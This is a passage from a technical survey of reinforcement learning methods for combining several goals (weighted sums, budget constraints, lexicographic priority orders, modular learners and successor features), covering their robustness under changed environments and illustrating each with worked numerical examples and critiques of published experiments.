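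That mechanism should help most when the disturbance is small and could come from any direction. Varying single actions does not get the agent around a large wall across a corridor, because the wall blocks every nearby route at once. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead proposes a bonus for visiting a wide variety of states, to protect against large, connected changes of this kind. Its grid-world tests compare no bonus, an action bonus and a state bonus under large walls, scattered obstacles and moved goals. For a fair comparison, each bonus is as large as it can be without reducing nominal performance by more than 5%.

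The loss can be much more than 5% in tasks that demand precision. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) found control problems that algorithms without the bonus learn but maximum-entropy algorithms fail to learn. In these tasks the right behaviour leaves little room for variation, and the bonus steers training towards states where random actions do little harm. In the ledge example, if the goal lies at the far end and there is no wider path, a policy with a large enough bonus may score higher on the training objective by staying put than by crossing.

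## Objectives that put goals in a fixed order

With worst-case training and entropy bonuses, the warehouse robot still has a single reward for safety, battery charge and deliveries. The usual ways to combine such goals are a weighted sum, a constraint with a budget, and a lexicographic order, which pursues a lower-priority goal only among policies that do well enough on the higher-priority ones.

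### Three ways to combine goals

Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ on the most important goal and $J_2(\pi)$ its return on the next. A weighted sum trains the policy on

$$J(\pi) = w_1 J_1(\pi) + w_2 J_2(\pi), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta\,(w_1 \nabla J_1 + w_2 \nabla J_2),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\beta$ for the step size. Suppose goal 1 is to avoid damage, goal 2 is to earn money, and both weights are 1. A short cut that pays 5 and does 6 points of expected damage is worth −1, so the policy refuses it. If the policy then observes that the payoff has risen to 10, the short cut is worth 4 and the policy takes it, just as the warehouse robot took the footpath when business picked up. Tripling the weight on damage only moves the point of reversal from a payoff of 6 to a payoff of 18.

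A designer who knows the largest possible payoff can choose a weight large enough to enforce the order. But some policies are not the best under any weights. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two goals, and the weights add up to 1. One of the extreme policies always has a weighted score of at least 5, while the balanced policy always scores 4. Choosing between the extremes by coin flip would average (5, 5), but it wouldn't help someone who wants both goals served in every episode.

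A constrained MDP instead sets a budget $d$ for the expected damage $C(\pi)$ and maximises $J_2(\pi)$ subject to $C(\pi) \le d$. The standard way to solve it uses a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a price per point of damage that rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta\,(\nabla J_2 - \lambda \nabla C), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C(\pi) - d)\big),$$

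where $\eta$ is the step size for the price. With a budget of 2, the best policy takes the short cut one time in three, whether it pays 5 or 10. Training at the higher payoff raises the price from 0.83 to 1.67 per point of damage and leaves the damage at 2. However, the price stops adjusting when training ends. A policy that trained only at a payoff of 5, and learned to trade money for damage at 0.83, would take the short cut every time at a payoff of 10 and do three times the permitted damage.

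The designer also has to know how little damage is achievable. If every available route does at least 3 points of damage, no policy can meet a budget of 2, and the penalty weight grows without limit. If a harmless route exists, the policy may still use up the whole budget.

A lexicographic objective measures the allowance from the best achievable level instead. Starting from the set $\Pi_0$ of all policies, it keeps a smaller set for each goal in turn:

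$$\Pi_i = \Big\{ \pi \in \Pi_{i-1} : \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{i-1}} J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi) \le \varepsilon_i \Big\}.$$

With a tolerance $\varepsilon_1$ of 0.6 on damage, the policy may take the shortcut one time in ten if a harmless route exists. If the least possible damage is 3, damage can reach 3.6 under the same tolerance. The table shows the best policy under each objective when training includes the payoff in question and refusing does no damage.

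| Objective | Short cut pays 5 | Short cut pays 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | never takes it | always takes it |
| Budget of 2 | one time in three | one time in three |
| Lexicographic, tolerance 0.6 | one time in ten | one time in ten |
| Lexicographic, tolerance 0 | never takes it | never takes it |

### Learning an ordered objective

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed two families of algorithms for such objectives. One family learns a separate table or network of action values, $Q_i(s, a)$, for each goal. To choose an action, the agent goes through the goals in order of priority and, for each, discards every action whose value is more than a tolerance $\tau$ below that of the best remaining action. It then picks at random from the remaining actions.

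Suppose the warehouse robot can wait, go round or use the footpath, with collision values of −0.1, −0.15 and −3. A tolerance of 0.2 rules out the footpath, however many parcels the robot could deliver that way. If waiting and going round are equally good for the battery, the robot picks whichever lets it deliver more parcels.

Learning uses the same filter. After an action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$, the update for goal $i$ is

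$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\Big(R_i + \gamma_i \max_{a' \in A_{i-1}(s')} Q_i(s',a')\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $A_{i-1}(s')$ contains the actions that survive the higher goals in $s'$. Ordinary Q-learning would take the maximum over all actions, and the robot would then value its deliveries as if it could use the footpath later.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy when the numbers of states and actions are finite, rewards are bounded, and either future rewards are discounted or every episode ends. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, with suitably shrinking learning rates. The tolerance must be positive but smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions in a state. This presumably means the smallest nonzero difference, because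 the lower-priority goals matter only when actions tie on the goals above them. Nobody knows this difference before training.

For any tolerance $\tau$, they proved that the eventual loss on each of the top two goals is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. With $\tau = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 10 points. The remaining goals have no such guarantee, because a looser filter can admit an action that is nearly as good for the top two and arbitrarily bad for the others.

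The other family trains a policy network directly. It raises the objective for goal $i$, written $K_i$, subject to the condition that each higher goal $j$ stays within $\tau$ of the level $k_j$ that training has already reached:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta_i\Big(\nabla K_i + \sum_{j<i} \lambda_j \nabla K_j\Big), \qquad \lambda_j \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_j + \eta\,(k_j - \tau - K_j)\big).$$

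If the best collision score so far is −2, the tolerance is 0.1 and the score has fallen to −2.6, a step size of 0.5 raises the weight on avoiding collisions by 0.25. The update is the same as in a constrained MDP, except that the best score minus the tolerance, $k_j - \tau$, replaces a budget chosen by the designer. All the goals train at once, but the step sizes for lower goals shrink faster, so the higher goals have effectively settled by the time the lower ones move. The method has the same convergence guarantee as the algorithm it builds on. With A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, it converges to a local optimum, and with PPO it converges to a global optimum under strong assumptions about the networks.

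These guarantees describe the end of training, and Skalse and colleagues do not claim that the agent is safe while it learns.

They compared three of their algorithms, based on DQN, A2C and PPO, with three constrained methods. RCPO limits the expected cost, AproPO keeps both reward and cost within bounds, and VaR_AC limits the probability that the cost exceeds a chosen level. Each algorithm ran ten times on each of three tasks.

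- **CartSafe** rewards an agent for keeping a pole high and charges it for moving the cart out of a safe zone. Every method except VaR_AC became quite safe. Among the safe ones, lexicographic DQN earned the most, about as much as ordinary DQN. The lexicographic versions of A2C and PPO cut the cost further and earned less.
- **GridNav** is a large grid with unsafe squares, where a random push moves the agent 10% of the time. Lexicographic DQN was the safest and never earned any reward. Lexicographic A2C and PPO were about as safe as RCPO and VaR_AC and earned more than either.
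- **Intersection** asks a car to cross dense traffic. All the methods collided about as often as a car that acts at random, but they still learned to reach the destination more often.

Skalse and colleagues describe the result on Intersection as graceful failure, since the algorithms improved the second goal when the first was too hard. That description seems too favorable for a car in traffic, because the objective put avoiding collisions first, and training produced cars that reached their destination more often without colliding less. The methods compared also have different targets, since a method with a budget is not trained to reduce costs below it.

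### Where a tolerance causes trouble

Tercan and Prabhu (2024) argue in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that Q-learning-style algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which does not hold for these problems. The equation assumes that the best way to continue from a state does not depend on how the agent got there. Suppose a robot's first goal is to arrive within 30 minutes and its second is to avoid rough ground. It reaches a junction where the smooth route takes 12 more minutes and the rough one takes 8. It should take the smooth route if it has been travelling for 15 minutes, but the rough one if it has been travelling for 21. A value table with one entry per junction and action cannot represent both choices.

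Earlier work had found that thresholded Q-learning fails when the top-priority objective gives rewards along the way, because the method ignores rewards the agent has already received. Tercan and Prabhu found another failure in a three-by-three maze. The agent starts in the middle of the bottom row, the goal is in the middle of the top row, and a penalty square lies between them. The first objective is to reach the goal and the second is to avoid the penalty. The direct route takes two steps, while the route that avoids the penalty, up the right-hand column, takes four. If the first objective only requires reaching the goal eventually, the four-step route is the best policy.

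With a reward of 10 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.9, going straight up from the start has a value of 9 and turning right has a value of 7.29, so the tolerance must be at least 1.71 to permit the detour. In the top right corner, stepping left into the goal has a value of 10, while bumping into the wall and staying put has a value of 9, so a tolerance of 1.71 permits that too. Bumping into the wall earns no penalty, so the second goal does not favour stepping left either, and the agent may stand beside the goal indefinitely. Choosing at random among tied actions would eventually get it there, but the objective does not ensure that it reaches the goal.

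A tolerance can allow the detour and still rule out the idling only if the discount factor is below about 0.62, but designers normally set it close to 1. A fixed threshold ("any value above 7 will do") has the same problem, because near the goal the value of every sensible action exceeds it.

The fault arises because each action's value is calculated on the optimistic assumption that the agent will head straight for the goal from the next step on, when it can use the tolerance again at that step.

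This does not contradict the convergence theorem of Skalse and colleagues, which requires a tolerance too small to permit any real sacrifice. Tercan and Prabhu acknowledge this, but object that so small a tolerance leaves only strict orders. In the maze, a strict order sends the agent through the penalty square, because a detour delays the reward, which counts as a loss on the top goal. The second goal then has no influence.

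*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies a condition under which no single reward can express a person's preferences and a list of rewards in strict priority order is necessary. If the preferences also don't depend on the past, some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting state. Constrained MDPs are not guaranteed to have such a policy, because the best action can depend on how much of the budget is left.

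### Removing the part of an update that hurts a higher goal

Tercan and Prabhu propose using gradients instead of values. Their Lexicographic Projection Algorithm improves the most important goal that has not yet reached its threshold, and removes the part of each update that would harm any goal ranked above it.

Suppose a policy has two weights and goal 1 takes priority over goal 2. The gradient for goal 1 is (1, 0) and the gradient for goal 2 is (−3, 1). Following goal 2's gradient lowers the first weight, which hurts goal 1, and so does following the sum of the two gradients, (−2, 1). Projecting goal 2's gradient onto the direction perpendicular to goal 1's gives (0, 1), which helps goal 2 and leaves goal 1 unchanged, at least for very small steps. Because real steps are larger, the algorithm can add a margin by keeping the update at an angle of less than 90 degrees to goal 1's gradient.

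On the maze task where the earlier methods fail, 4 of 10 training runs found a policy that succeeded in 90% of episodes. On a maze where avoiding bad squares took priority over speed, 7 of 10 runs did. The method can therefore solve problems that thresholded Q-learning cannot, though not reliably. Tercan and Prabhu used a basic training algorithm and suggest that a more stable one would do better.

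*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines projection with PPO. Each update considers the directions $d$ that satisfy $g_i \cdot d \ge 0$ for the gradient $g_i$ of every goal, and chooses the one closest to the gradient of the lowest-priority goal. Some updates use only the top one, two or three goals, with the number chosen at random, so that the lower goals don't dominate early experience and every goal is optimized at some point.

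They tested it on a flat map with an obstacle between the start and the target. The agent's goals, in order of priority, were to stay on the map, avoid the obstacle, and reach the target. After a million steps and over ten random seeds, their method achieved all three. The PPO version from Skalse and colleagues and the older projection method from Tercan and Prabhu scored higher on reaching the target but failed to avoid the obstacle, even though avoiding it had higher priority. With a second target added, the older projection method got stuck on the third goal, and the PPO version still ran into the obstacle.

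Qiu and colleagues attribute the older methods' results to their sensitivity to thresholds and multipliers, which a designer has to tune to the scale of the rewards. They designed the map and ran the competing methods themselves, so better tuning might narrow the gap. Still, the experiment shows that the order of goals in an objective is easily lost during training, even when the environment doesn't change. Their own method also scored higher on the fourth goal than on the third when they removed its random choice of goals.

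### Return first, robustness second

Robustness can be one of the ordered goals. *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2022) puts task return first and robustness to noisy observations second. The reverse order would favour policies that ignore their observations.

If noise shows the agent observation $y$ when the true state is $x$ with probability $T(y \mid x)$, the agent in effect follows the average policy

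$$\pi_T(x) = \sum_y T(y \mid x)\, \pi(y).$$

The second goal is to minimise $\frac{1}{2}\|\pi(x) - \pi_T(x)\|^2$, averaged over the states the policy visits. Suppose a policy has two actions, and noise makes it observe a different state half of the time. If it turns left with probability 0.9 in the true state and 0.5 in the other, the average policy $\pi_T$ turns left with probability 0.7, and the true state contributes $\frac{1}{2}(0.2^2 + 0.2^2) = 0.04$. During training, the agent acts on correct observations, and noise affects training only through this goal.

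They tested the method on three MiniGrid tasks, small grid worlds in which the agent sees a 7 by 7 patch in front of it. In LavaGap and LavaCrossing, the agent must reach a target without stepping into lava, and in DynamicObstacles it must avoid moving objects. Each number below is the median of 10 training runs, each scored over 100 episodes. The robust baseline is SA-PPO, which penalises reactions to the worst nearby observation. The last two columns show lexicographic PPO with uniform or Gaussian noise in its second goal.

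| Task and test noise | PPO | SA-PPO | Lexicographic, uniform | Lexicographic, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap, none | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| LavaGap, uniform | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| LavaGap, Gaussian | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| LavaCrossing, none | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| LavaCrossing, uniform | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| LavaCrossing, Gaussian | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
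| DynamicObstacles, none | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| DynamicObstacles, uniform | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| DynamicObstacles, Gaussian | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

On LavaCrossing, uniform noise lowered PPO's score by almost half and the lexicographic policy's by about 1%. Without noise, the lexicographic policy scored 0.93, slightly below PPO's 0.95, while SA-PPO scored 0.88. On DynamicObstacles, even the best policy lost 15% of its score under noise.

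The tests used the same two kinds of noise that the second goal used in training, which favours the lexicographic policies. The table provides a mild check on this. Policies trained with Gaussian noise still beat SA-PPO under uniform noise, but they did worse than those trained with uniform noise, by 0.16 on DynamicObstacles. The test noise was also random, which SA-PPO was not built for. Jarne Ornia and colleagues do not claim an improvement on every task.

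The comparison also does not isolate the effect of ordering the goals, because the lexicographic method and SA-PPO differ in their penalties as well as in how they weight them. A better test would have used the same penalty for both, with a fixed weight in one case and an ordered objective in the other. It is unclear, too, how strictly the order was enforced. Jarne Ornia and colleagues report a tolerance of 0.99 times the best return, which in their formula would let the policy lose 99% of that return. They probably mean that the policy had to keep 99%, since they say they wanted to deviate as little as possible from the first goal.

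A further experiment with A2C changed the second goal to penalise only changes of action that reduced return, so that the policy could react to noise where this did no harm. Under uniform noise on DynamicObstacles, this version scored 0.56, against 0.27 for ordinary A2C and 0.43 for A2C with the original penalty. On the two lava tasks, the original penalty did slightly better.

### Whether the order survives a shift

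The lexicographic definition compares expected returns in the training environment, so it fixes the order of the goals only there. Suppose two routes through the warehouse both cause no collisions in training, and the faster one passes a loading door that is always shut. Because the routes are equally safe in training, the robot learns to take the faster one, which allows more deliveries. In a warehouse where the door opens, it hits people. Training on a weighted sum would have led to the same route. Ordering the goals can only protect people from dangers that appear in training, and a tolerance weakens even that protection, because training will give up as much safety as the tolerance allows to improve the lower goals.

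A lemma in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a loose limit on the probability of a safety violation after the environment's context shifts. If the dynamics and safety costs vary smoothly with the context, the probability after a shift of size $\delta$ is at most $\alpha + L\delta$, where $\alpha$ is the probability before the shift and $L$ measures how sensitive safety is to the context. With $\alpha = 1\%$, $L = 0.1$ and a shift of 0.5, the limit is 6%. The designer rarely knows $L$, and the smoothness assumption fails for discrete changes, such as a door going from open to shut.

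Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied constraints under a shift by training eight constrained algorithms to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. They trained each policy on one patient, then ran it without further training on patients whose bodies responded differently. They measured the share of time blood glucose stayed in the target range and a risk index that penalises dangerous highs and lows.

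Seven of the eight algorithms kept the training patient in range 83% to 89% of the time, but the new patients only 74% to 78%. Kwon and colleagues set a limit of 5 on the average risk index, and each of the seven stayed below it in training but exceeded it on the new patients. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, performed about the same on both, but it kept the training patient in range only 37% of the time. Test episodes lasted seven simulated days instead of one, which may explain part of the decline, and training on a single patient is unusually narrow.

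One filter predicted each patient's glucose and steered the policy away from dangerous recommendations, which recovered up to 14 percentage points of time in range. The filter acts during use and does not change the policy, so the robustness is not built in.

The diabetes study shows that a policy that satisfies a constraint in training may not satisfy it elsewhere. It doesn't show whether a policy keeps its goals in order outside training, because none of the eight algorithms ranks its goals and the clinical measures don't separate one goal from another. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) lets the order depend on the kind of state the agent is in, but the designer has to specify those contexts in advance.

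No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a policy on ordered goals and then scored each goal separately under a substantial shift. Qiu and colleagues came closest. They added small random errors to the state on a map 10 units wide, and the agent still avoided the obstacle, but they did not test the other methods under the same errors. A more direct test would train one policy on an ordered list of goals and another on a weighted sum of them, with the weights tuned so that both policies score the same in training, then compare the two on each goal under the same shift.

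## Separate learners for separate goals when priorities change

A fixed order suits goals whose ranking never changes, but a robot's battery matters little when it is full and a great deal when it is nearly flat. A network trained on one combined reward learns only the total value of each action, not how much each goal contributed to it. Alternatively, a separate learner can be trained on each goal's reward, and their action values combined only when the agent has to act.

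Suppose an animal can go to an orchard or to a river bank. The food learner values the orchard at 2 and the river bank at 0.5, and the water learner values them at 0 and 1. The sums are 2 and 1.5, so the animal goes to the orchard. If thirst doubles the water values, the sums become 2 and 2.5, and the animal goes to the river bank without any new training. Another rule follows the learner that would lose more value if the animal took the other learner's preferred action. The food learner would lose 1.5 at the river bank and the water learner would lose 1 at the orchard, so the animal goes to the orchard. Doubling the water values raises the water learner's loss to 2, and the animal goes to the river bank. With two actions, this rule always agrees with the sum.

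A single network can also adapt if it observes how thirsty the animal is and has trained at many levels of thirst, but it has more to learn than separate learners do. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) gives the example of a rabbit that looks for food and avoids a wolf on a 5 by 5 grid. The rabbit, the food and the wolf can each be in 25 places, which makes 15,625 combinations, while a learner that only avoids the wolf has 625 to deal with. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues used this advantage to reach above-human scores in Ms. Pac-Man with a separate value function for each part of the reward.

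### Four needs and their set points

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) tested separate learners on homeostasis, the task of keeping internal quantities such as water or blood sugar near a target level, or set point. The agent lived on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different area. It saw the resources in the 3 by 3 patch around it and its own four internal levels. Each level rose when the agent stood on the matching resource and otherwise fell by 0.004 per step. All four started at 0.5 and had a set point of 5. The agent had to learn within a single episode of 30,000 steps.

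The baseline was one DQN. If $d_i$ is the distance of need $i$ from its set point, the network's reward at each step was the decrease in

$$D = \sqrt{d_1^4 + d_2^4 + d_3^4 + d_4^4}.$$

The modular agent had four DQNs, one per need, and took the action with the highest sum of values across them. Each network's reward was the decrease in its own $d_i^2$. This makes urgent needs count for more without hand-set weights, since reducing $d_i$ from 4 to 3 earns 7, while reducing it from 2 to 1 earns 3.

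Dulberg and colleagues varied how long the agents initially acted partly at random, from 1 to 10,000 steps. The single network improved with more random exploration. The modular agent's performance barely changed, and with just one step of exploration it matched or beat the best single networks. Their explanation is that when one learner's need drives the agent to a new place, the others gain experience there that they would not have sought.

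In the other experiment, one internal level was fixed at 20 halfway through training, a value the networks had never encountered. Over 50 runs of each agent, the single network's control of the other three levels got clearly worse and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady. The paper plots these results but doesn't quantify the gap. Both agents kept learning after the change, so this was not a zero-shot test.

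The baseline was well tuned in some respects. Dulberg and colleagues searched for the discount factor that suited the single network, found 0.5, and used it for both agents. They also gave both agents about 1.09 million adjustable weights. But the two agents had different rewards, and the difference matters most in the experiment with the fixed level. Suppose the agent brings one need from 2 away to 1 away while the others are on target. Both designs then pay a reward of 3. Once the fourth level is stuck at 20, it is 15 away from its set point, and the single network's reward for the same improvement is

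$$\sqrt{15^4 + 2^4} - \sqrt{15^4 + 1^4} \approx 0.033.$$

If the researchers applied the published formula throughout, the change cut the single network's reward for that improvement to about a ninetieth, while the learner responsible for the same need still received a reward of 3. The single network may have failed because its reward had almost vanished rather than because it was a single network. A fairer baseline would have trained one network on the sum of the four separate rewards.

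A longer study from the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), compared the two designs in various simulated environments. It reports that modular agents were robust when the environment changed and coped well as the number of needs grew. Based on its analyses, the group attributes this to the built-in exploration and to more efficient representations. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, also cites the results as evidence that the modular design is more efficient in complex environments.

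### When every learner plans to be in charge

Adding the learners' values can select an action that is not the best for any single goal. If three places are worth 3, 0 and 2 for food, and 0, 3 and 2 for water, the third has the highest sum, 4, and is a sensible compromise for an animal that can visit only one place. Such a compromise is sensible only if the values assume the same later actions. In ordinary Q-learning they do not, because each learner's values are computed as if the best action for its own goal will follow, and the agent cannot follow several such plans at once.

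*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which adding up the separate learners' values leaves the agent stuck. The agent can reach goal 1, reach goal 2 or stay put, and reaching either goal earns 1 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, each learner values staying put at 0.9, because it could still reach its own goal one step later. The sum for staying put is 1.8, while the sum for going to either goal is 1, so the agent stays put at every step and never reaches a goal. Breaking ties at random does not help, because staying put always has the higher value.

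The trap also occurs in a maze with three fruits in different directions from the agent, where a step towards one fruit is a step away from the other two. With a discount factor of 0.9, bumping into a wall, which keeps all three equally near, has a value of 2.43, while a step towards any fruit has a value of 2.36. In both examples, the trap disappears when the discount factor is 0.5 or less. Dulberg and colleagues used 0.5, which they had chosen to benefit the single network. At that setting, a reward ten steps away is worth about 0.1% of its full value, so their experiments provide little evidence about tasks that need planning.

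Smaller errors can occur without a trap. In a task from Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, an agent goes left or right, then makes another choice, and receives two kinds of juice that matter equally. Left is worth 3.5 and right 4.5, but the sum of the separately learned values is 5 for both, so the agent picks at random. Payoffs like these would produce those numbers:

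| Path | Options at the end | True value at weights of 0.5 | Sum of separate values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 7 of juice 1, or 3 of juice 2 | 3.5 | 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 3 = 5 |
| Right | 1 of juice 1, or 9 of juice 2 | 4.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5 |

The separate values count both options at the end of a path, although the agent can take only one.

### Making the learners plan for the same future

The most direct correction is to have every learner evaluate the action that the whole agent would take next. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) sets out the two update rules side by side. If learner $n$ receives reward $r_n$ and the agent arrives in state $s'$, both rules move the learner's value towards

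$$y_n = r_n + \gamma\, Q_n(s', a').$$

The faulty version sets $a'$ to the action with the highest $Q_n$, while the corrected version uses the action with the highest sum of values over all learners. On the left path above, both juice learners would then set $a'$ to taking juice 1. Their values would be 7 and 0, which gives the correct weighted sum of 3.5.

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) had already shown that adding the learners' values gives the best overall policy if each learner uses Sarsa, an algorithm that learns from the action the agent actually takes next. Laroche and colleagues proved that the version using the action with the highest summed value converges to the right values when every learner sees the full state. But giving every learner the full state loses much of the saving from using small learners.

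They tried it anyway with learners that saw only part of the state, in a maze game called Pac-Boy. The player earns 1 point for each fruit, loses 10 points on contact with either of two ghosts, and has 300 steps. The game has about $10^{28}$ states.

- Learners that planned only for themselves got stuck when the discount factor was high. With a low one they scored well, but became very unstable once the researchers added noise.
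- Learners that assumed random future actions never got stuck, but collected fruit near the ghosts inefficiently, since a random walk near a ghost usually ends badly. According to Laroche and colleagues, this was the version that had worked for Ms. Pac-Man.
- Learners that planned for the agent's actual next choice scored well and coped with noise, even though the proof did not cover them.

After the correction, the values describe what the agent does under its current priorities, so they become outdated when those priorities change. On the left path, a learner trained at equal weights gives juice 2 a value of 0. If juice 2 becomes four times as important as juice 1 (weights of 0.8 and 0.2), the path is worth 2.4, but the agent values it at 1.4 until the learners retrain. In Mahajan and Seymour's simulations with Sarsa learners, the values for one juice deteriorated while the agent pursued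 the other, which hindered a quick switch back. So the animal at the start of this section can adapt instantly only if its food and water values stay correct whatever it does next, for example when each trip is the whole task.

### Giving the priorities to the network

One way to keep the values correct is to make the priorities an input. Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single network that receives the state and a list of weights $\mathbf{w}$, one per goal, and outputs a separate value for each goal. The agent takes the action with the highest weighted sum. The learning target is

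$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\, \mathbf{Q}(s', a'; \mathbf{w}), \qquad a' = \arg\max_a \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}(s', a; \mathbf{w}).$$

This is the corrected rule again, except that the network learns different values for different priorities instead of overwriting the old ones.

A network can still forget priorities it has not encountered recently. Abels and colleagues therefore updated it on every stored experience twice, once with the current weights and once with weights drawn at random from those it had encountered before. They also had the agent store whole episodes, favouring those whose returns on the various goals differ most from the rest. A memory that keeps only the newest records would be of little use if silver became valuable after an agent had spent weeks collecting gold, because few of those records would involve collecting silver.

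They tested the method on Minecart, a game that the agent plays from images. A cart drives from its base to five mines, digs up two kinds of ore and sells them, and burns fuel on the way. The weights are the prices of the ores and the fuel. A trip that sells 1 unit of ore and burns 0.6 units of fuel is worth 0.2 when both weights are 0.5. If ore's weight falls to 0.3 and fuel's rises to 0.7, the same trip is worth −0.12, so the cart should stay at the base. The possible prices fall into seven regions, each with its own best policy.

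The researchers compared their method with adapted versions of several existing ones. Only theirs adjusted quickly after rare, abrupt price changes and also reached optimal behaviour when prices changed regularly. The more varied memory improved every method. However, the agent was told the prices and kept training after each change, so the results are evidence of fast recovery but weaker evidence of how the network would act under prices far from any it had encountered.

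### Separating what will happen from what it is worth

Successor features are another way to keep values valid under new priorities. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of measurable quantities $\phi$, such as litres of juice, so that $r = \phi \cdot \mathbf{w}$. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the successor features of an action are the expected discounted totals of those quantities,

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\phi_1 + \gamma\phi_2 + \gamma^2\phi_3 + \cdots\big], \qquad Q^\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot \mathbf{w}.$$

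The orchard and river bank might have successor features of (2, 0) and (0.5, 1). The arithmetic is the same as before, but here all four numbers describe one policy, so the sums are that policy's true values at any level of thirst.

*Successor features* alone only evaluate a policy, which may be a poor one under the new weights. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore combines them with generalised policy improvement, which stores several policies, calculates each one's value under the new weights, and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. In the juice example, suppose the agent has stored one policy that always seeks juice 1 and another that always seeks juice 2. Going left is worth 3.5 under the first policy and 1.5 under the second, while going right is worth 0.5 and 4.5. The agent compares the best value for each path, 3.5 and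 4.5, and correctly goes right. Each value comes from a single policy, so the agent avoids adding up the best outcome for each goal when no single policy could achieve them all.

*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) explains that the resulting policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as every stored policy. It may still not be the best available, however. If the left path also offered 6.5 of juice 1 and 2.9 of juice 2, that option would be worth 4.7. Neither stored policy would take it, since each could get slightly more of its own juice elsewhere on the path, so the agent would still go right and get 4.5. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) extended the method to deep networks and reports good policies on unseen tasks almost immediately.

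A change in the dynamics is harder to adapt to, because successor features record where actions lead. In simulated mazes with moving barriers, *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* found that agents with a successor representation, which predicts future visits to places, at first made errors similar to those of agents that store only action values. The successor representation agents then adapted faster and learned to avoid dead ends after a few trials. In *Composing egocentric and allocentric maps for flexible navigation* (2026), the goal and obstacles moved every 1,000 episodes. An agent that predicted both its position on the map and what lay around its own body relearned good routes much faster than one that predicted only its map position. Both agents got worse after every change before they recovered.

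### Changing how the values combine

Mahajan and Seymour propose a different repair, soft Q-learning, which subtracts a penalty when the policy departs from a default way of acting. With a default that treats all actions equally, the penalty amounts to the entropy bonus. They then combine the separate values with a soft maximum instead of a sum:

$$Q(s,a) = \tau \log \sum_i w_i\, e^{Q_i(s,a)/\tau},$$

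where $\tau$ is the temperature and the weights add up to 1. The combined values are exactly optimal, and each learner can go on learning about its own goal whatever the agent is currently pursuing.

But they are optimal for a different objective, which combines the rewards with a soft maximum, and this can change the decision. With $\tau = 1$ and water twice as important as food, the soft maximum gives the orchard 1.14 and the river bank 0.86, so the thirsty animal goes to the orchard, whereas the sum favours the river bank. The soft maximum favours an action that is excellent for one goal over one that is fairly good for both. Mahajan and Seymour acknowledge that it can fit human choices poorly when people are explicitly asked to maximise a weighted sum.

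In a test on a grid of four rooms with three goals, where the priority goal changed every 1,000 episodes, soft Q-learning collected more reward overall than the other methods. When the priority returned to an earlier goal, an agent with a successor representation took orders of magnitude more steps to reach it than the soft Q-learning agent did. The successor representation described the agent's current policy, so it had adapted to the most recent goal. Storing multiple policies, as generalised policy improvement does, might have reduced the problem.

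Mahajan and Seymour also found that ordinary modular Q-learning performed best only with a carefully chosen schedule for reducing randomness, which fits poorly with the earlier finding that modular agents hardly need exploration. Their grid is small, and the algorithms had information on which goal had priority. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the comparison between one deep network and several while giving both the same reward.

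### Units and importance

All the methods that add values depend on the scale of each learner's reward. Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the reward of the rabbit's wolf-avoiding learner by 10, as might happen if a different programmer had written it. The agent that added values then settled at a lower score on a separate scale that gave 1 for food, 0.5 for a step without food or wolf, and 0 for meeting the wolf. Adding values treats a change of units the same as a change of importance, which is why doubling the water values can represent thirst.

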